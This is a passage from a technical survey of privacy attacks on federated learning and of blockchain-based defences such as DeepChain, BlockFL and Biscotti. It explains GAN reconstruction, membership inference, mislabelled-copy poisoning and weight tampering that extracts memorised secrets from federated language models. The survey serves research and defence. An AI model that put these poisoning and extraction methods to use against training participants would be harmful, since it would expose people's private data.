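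In the MNIST test, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable digits even when participants exchanged only 10% of their parameters. It began to work well when the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. The mislabelling made the images visibly clearer after 50 passes over each participant's data, although Hitaj and colleagues show this only with sample pictures and don't measure the improvement. They also ran a test with 400 photos of 40 people, giving each of 40 honest participants one person's photos. An attacker with no data of its own reproduced a victim's face.

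The noise that Shokri and Shmatikov had proposed did not stop the attack at privacy budgets of 10 or 100 per parameter. At a budget of 0.01, both the attack and the training failed. The noise protects individual records, but the generator learns what a whole class has in common. Secure aggregation does not help either, because the attacker needs only the shared model.

### Typical images or actual records

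Hitaj and colleagues concluded that federated learning was "fundamentally broken". In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) objected that the attack produces typical members of a class rather than actual training images. The two resemble each other only if all members of the class look alike, as handwritten 3s or photos of one person do. When Melis and colleagues ran a GAN against a model that classifies faces by gender, it produced a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether a particular woman's photo was in the data. Any accurate classifier reveals something about what its classes look like. They also noted that the active attack requires one participant to hold all the data for the targeted class, and they knew of no deployment that met this condition.

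Hitaj and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might or might not count as a privacy violation. Generic medical records reveal little, but if every generated record describes a cancer patient, the attacker learns what kind of patients the victim treats. The attack would matter most in a system that learns to recognise people while leaving each person's photos on their own phone. The objections of Melis and colleagues seem right for most other uses.

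### Inferring properties

Melis and colleagues tried to infer information that the model's task does not require, such as whether the people in a participant's photos wear glasses when the task is to classify gender. Their passive attacker collects its own photos, some with the property and some without. In each round it computes gradients on both sets, trains a second classifier to tell them apart, and applies that classifier to the others' combined update. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random batch with the property above a random batch without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. With two participants and a gender classifier, the attacker reached 1.0 for sunglasses and 0.94 for eyeglasses.

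The active version adds a second output to the attacker's local model, which predicts the property. The attacker then trains on a combined loss:

L = (1 − α) · (loss on the main task) + α · (loss on the property)

The attacker uploads this gradient, and the shared model learns to represent data with and without the property differently, so honest participants' gradients also differ more clearly. (The paper's formula reverses the two weights, but its experiments treat α = 0 as the passive attack.) Melis and colleagues tested this on a gender classifier, looking for a particular person whose photos made up half of a single batch. The AUC rose as they increased α.

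This attacker sends every message the protocol requires, so Melis and colleagues still call it honest-but-curious. The cryptographic definition restricts a party's messages but not the data it uses to compute them. A proof of security against honest-but-curious parties therefore does not rule out the attack.

The attacker needs suitable examples, which are easy to find for glasses but harder for a named person. It does not always need many rounds. In a passive test on student reviews, it inferred the writers' gender with an AUC of 0.98 after two passes over the data. Melis and colleagues tested the active attack with only two participants. The passive attack on face photos still reached an AUC of about 0.8 with 12 participants, but deteriorated with more. Under federated averaging with three and five participants, it detected two people's faces but missed two others. Even a successful attacker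 may not know which participant the information came from.

### Testing whether a record was used

Membership inference asks whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if all the records come from patients with one disease. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, gave a participant an active way to find out. The attacker takes the record x that it wants to test and reverses an ordinary training step, moving the parameters w so that the loss on x rises:

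w ← w + γ ∂L(x)/∂w

γ sets the size of the step. The attacker uploads the altered parameters. If another participant holds x, that participant's training sharply reduces the loss on x again; otherwise the loss stays high, and repeating the step raises it further. The attacker feeds the gradients from several rounds into a classifier that decides whether x is a member.

The table shows the share of correct answers with four participants, one of them the attacker. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would give 50%.

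| Data | Only observing | With false updates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photos, AlexNet model | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photos, DenseNet model | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% |

False updates raised the attack's accuracy by only three to five percentage points, so most of the leak occurred without them. The attacker also knew a lot in advance. For the hospital data, Nasr and colleagues trained the attacker's classifier on 4,000 records known to be in the training data, although each participant held only 8,000. They also built a version that needs no such records, but tested it only on models trained without federated learning. The attacker used observations from five rounds, mostly late in training, when models have begun to memorise unusual records. In a test where the attacker did not falsify updates, its accuracy fell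 from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

The experiments distributed records among participants at random. Real federations may leak more because data differ from one participant to another. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that attackers can exploit such differences to infer membership.

### Mislabelled copies of the target

An attacker that is right 66% of the time is wrong about one patient in three, so *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) measures how many members an attacker can identify if it may misidentify only one non-member in 1,000 as a member. Its attacker is weaker than the others in one respect, because it adds false data to the training set once and afterwards only queries the finished model.

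The attacker has to add records that make the victim's copy of the target record change the result. Adding many copies of the target does not work, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the victim had supplied it. Suppose a simple classifier labels an image by a vote of the three most similar training images. To test whether the victim's data includes a particular photo of a ship, the attacker adds one copy labelled "ship", one labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck". If the victim's photo is in the data, the three closest images are that photo and the attacker's two exact copies, and "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it is not, the altered copy takes its place and "truck" wins.

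Several copies with the same wrong label affect a neural network much as they would affect a model that counts votes. They make the victim's correctly labelled photo an exception, and exceptions influence a model strongly. In one example with 16 mislabelled copies, the model's confidence in the correct label was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the real photo was in the data, and at most 2.4% when it was not. Without the copies, confidence was above 99.9% in both cases, and the two ranges largely overlapped.

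Eight false copies per target raised the share of members identified from 7% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 22% to 69% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary records lost the most protection. Among the 5% of CIFAR-10 photos that had been hardest to detect, four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. The attacker has to know the target at least approximately, but with enough false copies it no longer has to train dozens of comparison models to interpret the result.

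Tramèr and colleagues also considered an attacker who supplies half of the data, as one of two hospitals might, and has no specific target. When this attacker gave all its images the same label, the share of the other party's records that it could identify rose from 9% to 16%. In a language-model test, 64 false sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

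They did not test federated averaging. A malicious participant in that setting would see every intermediate model, which should help the attack, but many honest updates might outweigh a few false copies. Their warning about cryptography applies either way, because even a protocol that reveals only the finished model lets participants choose their own data, and this attacker doesn't need to see anything else.

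Limiting the loss that any one example can contribute defended against the targeted attack with little overhead. With a moderate limit, using more than one false copy made the attack less precise than using none. However, ordinary membership inference remained effective, and a moderate limit did not stop the attacker that supplied half the data.

### Secrets in language models

A GAN that imitates one class at a time is of little use against a model that generates text. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023) instead tried to extract exact phone numbers, passwords and similar secrets. They counted a secret as recovered if the model reproduced it word for word when given the harmless text before it.

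Their attacker saves the shared model after each round. Only some participants train in any round, and the model gradually forgets what earlier ones contributed, so an intermediate version can reveal more than the final one. Rashid and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unusual strings, such as card numbers, mainly changes a few layers near the end of the network. The attacker tampers with the weights in those layers, pushing them further in the same direction to strengthen the model's memorization of such strings.

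In tests that included Gemma, Llama-2 and GPT-2, the attacker recovered up to 71% of the secrets when it tampered during training, and up to 63% when it sent only honest updates. The attacker needs to know the kind of secret it is looking for and what text is likely to come before the secret, but it needs no help from the server.

### The maliciously curious client

Most research on reconstructing training data from gradients assumed that the server was the attacker. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) noted that little work had classified attacks by malicious participants. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a "maliciously curious client", a participant that poisons the model to reconstruct other people's images. The paper describes its analysis as the first of its kind, although Hitaj and colleagues had already combined false updates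 with image recovery. The new element is reconstructing the images from gradients.

This attacker acts alone, and the server is trustworthy. The attacker knows the shared model, the number of participants and the batch size, but not the others' data or individual updates. It may rejoin under another name if the server excludes it. In each round it does the following.

1. It subtracts the new shared model from the previous one and divides by the learning rate, which gives the combined gradient.
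2. It generates a guess for every image in every participant's batch, using an autoencoder, a network that can turn short codes into images.
3. It computes the gradients that these images would produce and combines them as the server might. Since it does not know the server's rule, it tries several, including averaging and imitations of the median and Krum.
4. It adjusts the codes until the result is as close as possible to the gradient from step 1.
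5. It submits a false update: a gradient with its signs reversed, random noise, or the result of training on backdoored images.

An attacker needs only two consecutive versions of the model to reconstruct data. The attacker sends a false update to make later reconstructions easier, because it prolongs the early stage of training, when models leak the most about individual images.

Yue and colleagues support this reasoning with a theorem about the reconstruction error in round t, assuming one local step per round and honest participants who add noise to their updates:

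error ≤ min{ O(ρ₀Δ + ρ₁σ + e₀), 2v/√p }

Δ is the square root of the total fall in the loss since training began, σ is the noise level, and e₀ is the largest error for any image in the first round. The coefficients are ρ₀ = 2R√(2Gt) and ρ₁ = 2√(2d)·RCt/(B√n), where n is the number of participants, d the number of parameters, B the batch size and C the clipping limit. G and R limit how abruptly the gradients and the reconstructed images can change. The last term is the greatest possible error between two images with p pixels and the same overall magnitude v.

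If poisoning keeps the loss from falling, Δ and the bound both stay small. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and showing that good training protects anyone would require a lower limit. The proof also assumes that all updates are honest and that the loss does not rise, which a successful poisoner would violate. The evidence for the attack therefore comes from the experiments.

The experiments divided MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images unevenly among ten participants, who trained with five local steps per round and batches of 100. All three kinds of false update gave lower reconstruction errors than passive observation. Reversing the signs generally worked best, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%, which any server that tests its model would detect. Backdoored images damaged the model less but also helped the attacker less. After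 ten rounds, they had lowered the reconstruction error by 1% to 11%, depending on the dataset and how the model's parameters were initialised.

More surprisingly, robust aggregation often made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did when the attacker only observed or planted a backdoor. Under Krum, for example, the attacker has to disentangle only one participant's update instead of ten. Robust rules can also slow training. With a passive attacker, Krum reduced accuracy on MNIST from 82.0% to 59.2%. But the effect on reconstruction varied. When the attacker reversed its signs on Fashion-MNIST, the median made reconstruction harder, while another filter, DnC, could make it easier.

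Noise added by honest participants also had mixed effects. During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise coincided with lower reconstruction errors, apparently because it held back training. Later, it could make reconstruction harder. This is consistent with differential privacy, which limits the leak but allows it to vary below that limit. An attacker who used backdoors or reversed signs still did better against noise combined with Krum than against no defence. Yue and colleagues reported that a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%.

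The experiments are small, and the objection that Melis and colleagues raised against GANs also applies. An autoencoder trained on similar images can produce plausible digits without any gradient, and Yue and colleagues do not report how close such digits would come to the originals. Their results are a good reason to test robustness and privacy together, but do not show that robust aggregation generally exposes participants' data.

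Differential privacy can also protect a participant's whole dataset instead of single records, which in theory limits all the attacks that Melis and colleagues studied. When they tried it with up to 30 participants, the added noise prevented the model from learning. They expected it to work only with thousands of participants, far more than a typical group of hospitals or banks has.

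## DeepChain, 2018–2019: encrypted gradients, smart contracts and deposits

Secure aggregation and robust aggregation are hard to combine because the first hides every update, including false ones, while the second has to compare updates to limit their influence. Neither gives anyone a reason to take part. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2018) proposed DeepChain, a system that encrypts the updates, replaces the server with a blockchain, and makes participants lock up money that they lose if they break the rules. The group, based at Jinan University in Guangzhou, posted the first version of the paper in July 2018 and the last of six revisions in November 2019.

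### Three faults in earlier designs

Weng and colleagues objected to the assumption that the server is honest but curious, because a malicious server may break the participants' privacy. Phong and colleagues had encrypted gradients to protect them from a curious server, but a malicious one could try to obtain the decryption key from one of the participants.

A malicious server can also make the result incorrect by leaving out a gradient, counting one twice or changing the parameters, and participants who receive only the new model cannot easily tell. Participants can send incorrect gradients too. The strongest version of secure aggregation from 2017 protected privacy against a dishonest server, but it did not prove that the server had added the updates correctly.

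Finally, federated learning lacked an effective incentive for participants who distrust one another. A hospital or company that joins exposes its data to some risk and pays for the computing. It may also worry that others will receive the same model for less effort. Weng and colleagues wanted to reward honest work, both by the participants who train the model and by whoever combines their gradients.

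### Participants, workers and DeepCoins

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest outside account of the protocol. DeepChain's participants, called parties, each hold private data but have too little data or computing power to train a good model alone. A second group, the workers, process transactions and build the ledger's blocks, as Bitcoin's miners do. They also replace the server by adding up gradients they cannot read.

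Payments use a currency called DeepCoin. Participants and workers start with equal amounts, and the first block of the chain records who owns which coins. Training then proceeds as follows, with steps 3 to 6 repeating until the model is good enough.

1. A participant publishes an asset statement, which says what it can bring to a training task, in order to find partners.
2. Participants with similar tasks form a group and agree on the information they need to train together securely.
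3. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data, encrypts it, attaches a proof that the encryption is correct, and submits both to a smart contract called the Trading Contract. A manager chosen from the group coordinates the exchange.
4. Workers add up the encrypted gradients and report the result to a second smart contract, the Processing Contract.
5. The Processing Contract verifies the result, and the group can then update the model's parameters.
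6. The participants cooperate to decrypt what they need for the next training step.

Those who keep the ledger use a consensus protocol to agree on which transactions took place. DeepChain calls the building of one block a "round", so a single training round may take several block rounds.

### Encrypting, adding and decrypting a gradient

DeepChain encrypts gradients with threshold Paillier encryption. Take again the three participants who hold 3, 5 and 2, and let N = 3 × 5 = 15, so that N² = 225. (A secure N has more than 600 digits.) Each participant picks a random r and computes

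Enc(m) = 16ᵐ · r¹⁵ mod 225

The decryption key is a number d with two properties. It is a multiple of 4, which is the smallest number that both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1 divide, and it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. The number 16 satisfies both. Raising a ciphertext C to the power d then gives

Cᵈ = (1 + N)ᵐᵈ · rᴺᵈ = 1 + mN (mod N²)

The first property turns the random factor rᴺᵈ into 1. The second reduces (1 + N)ᵐᵈ to (1 + N)ᵐ, which equals 1 + mN because all later terms in the expansion are multiples of N². Subtracting 1 and dividing by N gives m.

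To divide the key, somebody splits 16 into a sum, here 5 + 2 + 9, and gives each participant one part.

| Participant | Gradient | Random r | Ciphertext | Key share | Partial decryption of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 53 | 5 | 176 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 49 | 2 | 76 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 58 | 9 | 26 |

A worker multiplies the ciphertexts and obtains 53 × 49 × 58 mod 225 = 101, an encryption of the total. Each participant raises 101 to the power of its own key share, which gives the numbers in the last column. Multiplying these adds the exponents, so the product is 101 to the power 16, which is 151 mod 225. The total is then (151 − 1)/15 = 10. The group learns this sum without anyone holding the whole key during decryption.

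The same key would decrypt any single ciphertext. Raising A's 53 to the power 16 gives 46, and (46 − 1)/15 = 3. A's privacy therefore depends on B or C refusing to help decrypt anything but the total. It also depends on how the group creates the key, because a person who splits it into shares can keep a copy. The participants can avoid this by using a further protocol to generate their shares jointly.

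The patent application for the system, *Auditable Privacy Protection Deep Learning Platform Construction Method* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020), is loosely worded on this point. It describes participants collecting all the key shares and then using them to decrypt the updated parameters. If participants exchanged the shares themselves (5, 2 and 9 in the example) rather than the partial decryptions, anyone who collected them all could add them up to get the key and decrypt every individual gradient they had access to. A proper threshold scheme avoids this, and the wording may just be shorthand, but an implementation that followed it literally would lose most of the protection after one round.

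The patent's version also requires every participant's share for decryption. This gives the best protection against collusion, because one honest participant can prevent the others from decrypting its gradient. But if a participant drops out, the group can be left unable to decrypt the sum. A threshold below the full number allows decryption when some participants are absent, but it also lets that many colluding participants read everyone's gradients.

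### Proving that a ciphertext is correct

Almost any number below N² is a valid Paillier encryption of some value; the only exceptions share a factor with N. A proof of correct encryption therefore has to show that the sender knows the encrypted value, not just that the ciphertext is valid.

Additive encryption allows a participant to manipulate a gradient it cannot read. Suppose B takes A's ciphertext from the ledger, raises it to the power 1,000, and submits the result, an encryption of 1,000 × 3, as its own gradient. With a realistically large N, the decrypted total is 3 + 3,000 + 2 = 3,005. B divides this by 1,001 and gets about 3.002, which is very close to A's gradient of 3.

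A standard proof of knowledge would prevent this, since B does not know the number in the ciphertext it submits. Such a proof for A's honest ciphertext c = 53, which encrypts m = 3 with r = 2, runs as follows.

1. A picks two random numbers, say a = 4 and s = 7, and sends T = 16⁴ · 7¹⁵ mod 225 = 223.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say e = 2.
3. A sends z = a + em = 10 and u = s · rᵉ = 28.
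4. The checker computes 16ᶻ · u¹⁵ mod 225 and T · cᵉ mod 225, and accepts if they agree. Both are 7.

The answer z does not reveal m, because the random a could have had any value. A sender who doesn't know m might prepare an answer to one challenge, but not to two, because two correct answers with the same T would reveal m by subtraction: z − z′ = (e − e′)m. When there are many possible challenges, the sender has almost no chance of guessing the right one in advance.

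On a ledger, the sender can compute the challenge itself, without waiting for a checker to reply, by hashing c, T and its own name. A hash function turns any text into an unpredictable number, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. Without the name, B could copy A's proof along with A's ciphertext.

The other steps are easier to audit. Adding encrypted gradients means multiplying their ciphertexts, which requires no secret, so anyone with access to the ciphertexts can repeat the multiplication and compare results. For joint decryption, each participant can publish a reference number computed from its key share and later prove that the same share produced its partial decryption. These checks address much of the concern about malicious servers, because they expose a worker that omits a gradient or changes the total, without anyone having to trust it.

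### Deadlines and forfeited deposits

Proofs expose wrong messages, but they cannot force anyone to send a message. Joint decryption is especially vulnerable to participants who withhold their shares. Suppose A and B have published their shares, 176 and 76. C can combine these with its own share, 26, to learn that the total is 10, and then withhold the 26 so that only C has the updated model.

*Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a 2023 survey, identifies two mechanisms as the core of DeepChain's incentive design, a trusted time clock and a secure monetary penalty. The clock sets a deadline for each operation in a contract. The penalty applies to the two stages at which participants depend on one another, collecting gradients and decrypting the result. Before each of these stages, the contract freezes a deposit from everyone involved. It then returns the deposits of participants who send a correct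 message in time and divides the remaining deposits among those honest participants.

For example, if four participants each deposit 30 DeepCoins and one withholds its partial decryption, the other three can receive 10 each. This gives them some compensation for the wasted round, though they still cannot decrypt the model if the scheme needs all four shares. Under DeepChain's notion of fairness, as Bouhata and colleagues describe it, participants who are punctual and correct never pay a penalty and receive compensation when others misbehave.

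An honest hospital that misses a deadline because its network fails for an hour loses its deposit, just as a saboteur would. This may be acceptable for a few institutions with reliable servers, but it would suit phones poorly, because they disconnect so often that secure aggregation was designed to tolerate dropouts. Sharing out forfeited deposits also gives participants a small financial incentive to make others fail, for example by blocking a rival's connection just before the deadline.

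The deterrent depends on what a DeepCoin is worth. The initial coins are free, so the threat of losing them deters participants only if they need the coins later or can sell them. If every newcomer received the same allocation, one actor could pose as many participants and collect a new deposit each time. In their patent application, Weng and colleagues attach user and administrator identities to transactions, which makes this Sybil attack harder in a closed group, but an open network would need some other barrier.

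### When honest work pays

The incentive argument for DeepChain rests on two conditions, compatibility and liveness. Compatibility means that honest behaviour is each participant's best choice. Liveness means that participants and workers have reason to keep contributing, so that training continues. Both conditions depend on the people who take part valuing the trained model and responding to gains and losses. The argument therefore does not cover a participant who wants to ruin the model and will accept any loss to do so.

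A simplified calculation shows how far deposits can secure compatibility. Let v be the value to a participant of the group's model if that participant trains honestly, v′ the value if it sends made-up numbers instead, c the cost of training, and D the deposit. The cost of encryption can be left out because it is small and the same for everyone.

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Train honestly and meet the deadlines | v − c |
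| Skip training and break a rule that the contract can check | at most v − D |
| Skip training and encrypt made-up numbers correctly | v′ |

Honesty beats an open breach of the rules whenever D is larger than c, and a group can set D as high as it likes. But D does not appear in the last row. Honesty beats correctly encrypted nonsense only if

v − v′ > c

so the participant has to care more about its own contribution to the model than about the cost of training. In a large group it may not. If the model is worth 100, training costs 5, and leaving out one participant's data reduces the value to 97, then the free-rider ends up with 97 and the honest participant with 95. If all of them reason in this way, nobody trains and the model is worth nothing.

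Bouhata and colleagues write that DeepChain rewards or penalises participants according to their contribution. The contract can count contributions and check the attached proofs, but it cannot determine whether an encrypted gradient improved the model. The claim of incentive compatibility is therefore convincing for workers, whose job anyone can redo, and for the participants' duty to deliver decryption shares, but much less so for the training itself, unless the group adds a way to measure quality. Researchers later tried to design systems that score contributions for this reason.

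Bouhata and colleagues add one weakness, which also concerns the model's value. They think the security problem would need to be redefined if DeepChain extended that value to transfer learning, in which somebody adapts a trained model to another task.

### The Corda prototype

Weng and colleagues built a prototype by connecting a deep-learning module to Corda 3.0, a ledger platform developed mainly for financial institutions. They measured encryption performance, training accuracy and, in a revision of the paper, time cost, and concluded that the system was feasible.

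The patent application describes an implementation in three layers. The training layer computes parameters, the encryption layer encrypts and decrypts them, and the blockchain layer records them. Five programs, which Corda calls flows, connect the layers.

| Flow | What it does |
|---|---|
| Param Upload | records a participant's encrypted parameters and deposit |
| Updated Param | records the new encrypted parameters computed by a worker, who gains a reward once others have verified the result |
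| Updated Param Return | notifies the permitted participants that an update is ready |
| Decrypt Share | gathers the key shares, together with a further deposit |
| Download Param | gives the permitted participants the updated parameters |

Each flow creates a transaction that replaces an old record, or state, with a new one. The participants involved sign the transaction, a contract checks whether it is valid, and Corda's own consensus mechanism keeps the copies consistent. Users can automate the sequence so nobody has to confirm each step.

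This arrangement is more private and less open than the word "blockchain" may suggest. The administrator and participants can see an upload, and authorised workers can read the encrypted parameters they have to add, but outsiders can see neither. Restricting access limits who can collect ciphertexts for a later attack, but it also means that only members of the group can carry out the audit. A patient whose records were used in the training could not check anything. The design also keeps an administrator, whose identity appears in most of the flows. The group does not have to trust the administrator with the arithmetic, although it still relies on somebody to manage access.

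*AGAPECert* (2022), which proposes a rival framework for auditable computation, calls DeepChain's prototype a simulator. It contrasts DeepChain's two fixed contracts, one for trading and one for processing, with its own more general programs. *AGAPECert* also requires users to trust a compute engine, whereas DeepChain relies on the ledger for its audit trail.

Running DeepChain on Corda tests whether the encryption, contracts and training can work together. It provides little evidence about a network of self-interested workers who compete to build blocks, because Corda supplies the consensus. Encryption speed and model accuracy also cannot show whether a deposit of a given size changes how people behave. Testing that would require an experiment with participants who could gain by cheating.

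The general properties of Paillier encryption give a rough idea of how much data DeepChain would produce at larger scale. With a 2,048-bit N, each ciphertext takes 512 bytes, so encrypting a million 16-bit gradient entries one at a time would turn 2 megabytes into 512 megabytes. Packing several entries into each ciphertext reduces this. With ten participants, each entry needs about 20 bits to leave room for the sum, so around 100 entries fit into one ciphertext and the upload falls to about 5 megabytes, not counting the proofs. Because the ledger stores every upload permanently, ten participants would add about 50 megabytes to each full copy in every training round, or 50 gigabytes over 1,000 rounds.

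Joint decryption also takes time. *Privacy-preserving Decentralized Deep Learning with Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) tested threshold Paillier with 4,096-bit keys in a network without a server. The number of modular exponentiations, the slowest operation, grew linearly with each user's number of connections. A newer encryption scheme that processes many values in parallel was significantly faster, especially with large keys. Users in a network without a server combine values with their own neighbours, whereas a DeepChain group decrypts one common total, so DeepChain's computation need not grow in the same way. The comparison still suggests that Paillier is slow for large models.

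### Honest encryption and honest training

Weng and colleagues say in the patent application that the incentive mechanism "guarantees the validity of the parameters", since anyone who submits invalid ones forfeits a deposit. They later define the reliability of parameters as their correct encryption under the Paillier algorithm. The proofs in DeepChain show no more than this, which is much weaker than showing that the gradients are genuine.

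| Stage | Faults that the checks can expose | Faults that remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Asset statement | none | claiming data that the participant does not have |
| Encrypted gradient | reusing a ciphertext whose content the sender does not know | random numbers, false labels, a planted backdoor |
| Addition by workers | an omitted, repeated or altered gradient | a false gradient that the worker added correctly |
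| Joint decryption | a wrong or missing partial decryption | use of the decrypted result to infer private data |

To show that a gradient came from honest training, a participant would have to commit to a dataset in advance and prove that it ran the agreed calculation on that dataset. Even this would not show that the data were real, because no calculation on the ledger can check the data against their source. A hospital could commit to invented scans and compute a correct gradient from them.

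The encryption also rules out the usual fallback defences, such as Krum and the median. Krum requires computing distances between updates, and the median requires sorting them, but workers can only add Paillier ciphertexts. This leaves them with a plain sum, which a single malicious participant can steer wherever it wants. In a group of ten, an attacker could multiply its backdoored update by ten, encrypt the result and attach a valid proof. The Processing Contract would confirm only that the workers had added it correctly.

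The participants might notice the damage after decrypting the new model if its accuracy fell, but a well-made backdoor would not noticeably lower accuracy. If they did suspect an attack, they could agree to decrypt the suspicious gradients and identify the senders, because the ledger stores every encrypted gradient with its sender's identity. However, this would also expose the gradients of honest suspects, and if decryption requires every key share, the culprit could block it by withholding theirs.

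Later research has not produced a simple way to close the gap. A proof of learning is evidence that somebody carried out a training run. According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), attacks have broken earlier versions, and theoretical results indicate that a version secure against arbitrary malicious behaviour is hard to construct. The paper therefore aims for a weaker goal, incentive security, which means that a rational participant should gain nothing by cheating. Weng and colleagues wanted something similar from deposits, but incentive security applies to the training run itself, and it still does not protect against somebody who will accept a loss.

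*PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a central server, requires verifiable evidence from participants and also compares their updates. Each participant commits to its update with a hash, which exposes exact copies of another participant's update. A minimum size catches updates too small to come from real training. But a free-rider can pass both checks by copying an update and changing it slightly, so that the hash differs but the overall length stays the same. The comparison also misses malicious updates designed to stay within the normal range. With four attackers among 20 participants, *PoCQ* found that such updates did less harm than rejecting honest ones would have, although this margin shrinks as the share of attackers grows. The method fails completely once attackers control half the network. DeepChain's checks on training are weaker than these because they don't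 test an update's size or direction.

### What the decrypted sum reveals

DeepChain hides individual gradients from the workers and, as long as the key shares are safe, from other participants. But the group must decrypt the combined result to continue training, so colluding participants can still subtract their own contributions from it, as in every protocol that reveals a sum. DeepChain's way of forming groups makes this weakness easier to exploit. An attacker could publish several attractive asset statements under different names, recruit one real hospital, and recover its gradient after the first round without breaking any encryption.

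Even without collusion, the sum can contain recognisable data. If four participants each compute a gradient on 25 photos, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of 100. Boenisch and colleagues' passive server recovered some images exactly from batches of that size. A DeepChain participant could apply the same method after every training step, and could first subtract its own contribution to isolate the others'. It would not know which of the others had supplied a photo, though the photo's content might reveal it.

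Attacks in which participants falsify their updates also still work, because they require only the shared model. For example, a participant running the GAN attack would encrypt its false gradient correctly, meet every deadline and get its deposit back. DeepChain reduces the server's power much more than that of other participants, who all receive the sum of the updates the server used to see.

Adding noise to the gradients could limit the leak but would make the model somewhat less accurate. *Auditable Homomorphic-based Decentralized Collaborative AI with Attribute-based Differential Privacy* (Yeh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related blockchain design meant to avoid this loss of accuracy. Participants upload the noise separately in encrypted form, and an additional service decrypts the total noise and sends it to them so they can correct the model. This keeps exact values from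 outsiders who read the ledger. But participants can remove the total noise and again compute the exact sum of the gradients, so the design does not protect them from one another. It also assumes that all participants follow the protocol.

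## Blockchains in place of the central server, from 2018

Several designs from 2018 onwards, including DeepChain, replaced the central server with a ledger. All give participants a shared record of the training, but they differ in who computes the new model, who checks the updates and what the ledger stores. These choices determine how much damage a dishonest participant can do and how many people can see each participant's updates.

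### BlockFL and updates that everyone can read

*Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) identifies two problems with the usual central-server design. A faulty server spoils the model for everyone, and devices with a lot of data get no reward for contributing more. The paper's alternative, BlockFL, consists of devices that train the model and miners that build the ledger. The miners can be other devices or separate machines such as mobile base stations.

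1. Each device trains on its own data and sends its update to a randomly chosen miner, along with the time the training took.
2. The miners exchange the updates, check them and collect them in candidate blocks.
3. The miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, known as proof of work. The winner's block joins the chain.
4. Every device downloads the block and computes the new model from the updates in it.

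Because each device does the averaging itself, no single machine can give everyone a wrong model. The check in step 2 is meant to catch devices that exaggerate how many examples they hold, by comparing the number claimed with the training time. Devices report their own times, so Kim and colleagues rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the device's processor, to prevent false reports. The check is still weak, because an update trained on false labels for the expected time would pass.

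BlockFL also stores every update unencrypted. Kim and colleagues assumed that nobody could derive the raw data from an update, although Phong and colleagues had shown otherwise a year earlier. Any miner or device can therefore try to reconstruct the raw data, and so can anyone who obtains a copy of the chain years later, perhaps with better methods.

### What a ledger guarantees

It is easy to confuse four properties when a system records its training on a blockchain:

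- **Permanence:** nobody can change an old entry without the others noticing.
- **Agreement:** all honest parties hold the same entries in the same order.
- **Correct computation:** the new model follows from the recorded updates by the agreed rule.
- **Good input data:** the updates come from honest training on real, correctly labelled records.

A ledger by itself only keeps records permanent and ensures that participants agree on them. Suppose five hospitals report changes of 2, 3, 2, 3 and −40 to a parameter, and the last hospital has deliberately mislabelled its scans. That hospital signs its update, the miners verify the signature and agree on the block, and every copy of the ledger now contains the −40. The average is −6, whereas the honest hospitals' average is 2.5. The signature will help an investigator later, but by then the update has already damaged the model.

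If a dishonest aggregator posts −9 as the average, the hospitals can agree just as firmly that it posted −9, but somebody has to repeat the calculation to discover the error. This is easy if the five updates are readable. If the ledger holds only their hashes and the aggregator withholds the files, nobody else can repeat the calculation.

In *SoK*, a review of verifiable federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) also point out that an audit trail does not establish that the recorded actions followed the rules, so each claim needs its own evidence. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) requires such evidence before an update can count. The trainer commits to its model and to a private test batch, then proves that the model reaches a stated loss on that batch. The proof shows that the trainer calculated the loss correctly, but the trainer also chooses the test batch, so a poisoner could commit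 to one with false labels.

### Biscotti

*FLChain* (Bao, Su and colleagues, 2019) proposed a design that protects updates on the ledger through encryption and joint decryption, much as DeepChain does. According to *Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024), FLChain has no explicit defence against poisoning and suits only small models and a few participants.

*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) was designed to filter out poisoned updates while keeping honest ones private. In each round, a lottery based on the previous block selects participants to supply noise, verify updates and aggregate them. The chance of selection depends on a participant's stake, a score for past contributions, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting into many identities.

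Biscotti also uses commitments. A commitment, written COMM(x), is a short value that binds its creator to x without revealing x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two committed values.

1. Before the first round, every participant commits to the noise it will supply in each later round.
2. A participant computes its update Δ and collects noise vectors ζ from several others, whom a private lottery has picked for it.
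3. It sends the verifiers the masked update Δ + Σζ, with commitments to Δ and to each ζ. The verifiers check that COMM(Δ + Σζ) = COMM(Δ) · ∏COMM(ζ).
4. Each verifier runs Multi-Krum on the masked updates and signs the commitments of those that pass.
5. A participant with signatures from a majority of verifiers divides its unmasked update into secret shares and gives them to the aggregators.
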